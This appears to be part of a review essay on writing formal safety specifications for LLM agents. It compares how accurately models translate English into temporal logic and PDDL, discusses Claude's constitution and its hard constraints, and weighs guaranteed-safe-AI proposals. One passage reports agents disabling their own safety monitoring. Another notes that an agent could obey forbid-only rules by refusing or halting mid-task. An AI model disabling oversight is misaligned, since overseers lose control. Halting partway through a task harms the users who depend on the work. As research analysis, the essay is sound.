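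Nobody reviews Sapien's policies before they take effect, so their value depends on how well a language model translates English into formal rules. A program can easily check that a formula is well formed, but it is much harder to check that the formula means what the user wanted.

Consider the instruction "close the cover before firing the thrusters" in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states. Here G means "always" and U means "until":

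| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G(firing → closed) | The cover is closed during every firing |
| (¬firing) U closed | Nobody fires the thrusters until the cover has been closed once |

Both formulas parse and are defensible readings of the English, but the second allows someone to close the cover, open it again and fire.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a test in which GPT-4o, a 2024 model, turned descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. Almost all of its output was valid, and about a quarter was correct. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) and *LTLGuard* (2026) describe systems that help language models write temporal logic, with a similar gap:

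| Translation | Well formed | Right meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Whole planning problems into PDDL, GPT-4o | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| English into temporal logic, *NeuroNL2LTL* | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| English into temporal logic, a small model in *LTLGuard* | 92.8% | 67.1% |

Results are far better when an expert has already written the domain model. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, gave six language models from 2025 a finished domain model and asked them to translate only the goal. The language models answered 92 to 96 per cent of 90 requests correctly, with one syntax error among them. Half of the requests could not be expressed in the domain model, and the correct answer was to say so, but each language model still wrote a goal for two to four of these 45. A planner given such a goal would work towards something the user had not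 asked for.

Newer models still make errors when they write formal specifications. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, checked each translated problem with a parser, a planner, a plan validator and a second language model acting as critic. A problem could pass all four checks and still misstate the starting situation or the goal. Translations by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were accepted at high rates but agreed less reliably with the reference version. In *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026), only 26.9 per cent of GPT-5's specifications in TLA+, a language for designing computer systems, passed model checking.

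*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that current models often translate a requirement correctly if its trigger, response and period are clear. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) reports that models succeed less often as the formula becomes more complex, and that the length of the English matters less. A rule such as "if the pressure exceeds 12 bar, close the valve within two seconds" is therefore a good candidate for automatic translation.

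A second language model may not be a reliable reviewer. In *Text2World* (2025), a language model asked to tell sound PDDL domain models from faulty ones was right 55 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Newer models may do better.

Researchers have also checked robots' plans against rules written in temporal logic. Dantas and colleagues describe a project in which a language model divides work among several robots and a program checks the result for collisions and tasks in the wrong order. In a study of household agents, checks during the task reduced unsafe actions by 65 per cent. The reviewers give seven of the field's nine main claims their lowest certainty rating, because each rests on one or two studies of narrow tasks.

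### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, mostly relies on good judgement rather than clear rules and decision procedures, and it explains its reasons to the model. It also includes a few "hard constraints" on things Claude should never do. Fortune (2026) reports that one of these forbids meaningful help with bioweapons attacks.

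Anthropic argues that rules may not cover every situation, and that a highly capable model can be trusted to use its judgment, as experienced professionals are, rather than follow a rigid checklist. It also expects a model to handle new situations better when it has been given reasons than when it has been given unexplained rules. The argument for hard constraints is that some harms are so severe that reliable refusal is worth an occasional wrong refusal. Lawyers face a similar choice between rules and standards, and here the choice depends on how severe the harm could be.

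The hard constraints only forbid actions, so Claude can obey all of them at once by refusing. An agent could likewise satisfy Weld and Etzioni's `dont-disturb` constraints by doing nothing. Refusal is usually harmless in a conversation, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable.

The legal scholar Yuval Shany, quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, praises the constitution's detail and openness but notes that many parts offer broad principles instead of clear rules. Dantas and colleagues make a stronger objection to Anthropic's earlier list of principles from 2022, arguing that two principles can conflict and that nobody can prove a model has complied with any of them.

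That objection applies to the new document's explained reasons, and partly to its hard constraints. No formula separates "meaningful" help with a weapon from an ordinary biology lesson. A hard constraint also works only if training has taught the model to respect it, whereas an interlock blocks the action whatever the model has learned. In October 2026 OpenAI reported a case where a limit was left to interpretation and agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

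### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets a much stricter standard, that an AI system should come with a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee relies on a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must hold, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model.

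Suppose the verifier proves that the chance of a violation in the model is at most ε. If the model's probability for any event is wrong by at most δ, the chance of a violation in the real world is at most

ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 per cent, this limit is slightly above 1 per cent, and almost all of it comes from δ. The verifier can calculate ε, but someone has to justify δ by comparing the model with the world.

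Supporters have two answers to this. The first is that the model of an action's effects only has to cover those that matter to the specification, and should overestimate them where possible. For a shell command, an engineer could assume that the program may change anything in one folder, then run it on an isolated system where it can't reach anything else. A guarantee that files elsewhere stay intact then depends only on the isolation, and nobody has to predict what the program will do.

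The second answer is to let machines learn the model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a model from experience, in a form a verifier can analyse, and that detect and correct departures from the specification as they go. It cites early work on learned models with measurable error. If this succeeded for open-ended tasks, engineers would no longer have to write the whole model by hand.

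Sceptics doubt that either route can produce a good enough model. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review of 163 works, Yu (2026) argues that accurate prediction does not establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or evaluation can carry through into decisions. A small average error may also be misleading, since a planner that searches for the best-scoring plan can select exactly those plans that the model scores wrongly. Dantas and colleagues add that a proof about a mistaken model gives false assurance. They found no system that offered a formal guarantee for an agent's whole task.

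Overestimating effects also works less well for emails than for files. If the model of an email's effects includes anything a reader might do in response, no email can satisfy the specification "cause no harm". A developer can prove that an agent meets a narrower specification, such as "send nothing to anyone outside the company", but the agent could still mislead a colleague into an expensive mistake.

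The sceptics therefore have a strong case about general harm, while Agent-C and Sapien support the case for written constraints on narrower matters, such as which accounts an agent may pay and in what order it must act. SafeCap's proofs are similarly narrow, but they rely on signalling principles that railways developed over two centuries. Developers of language-model agents have had only a few years to learn which rules about payments, emails and shell commands prevent harm.
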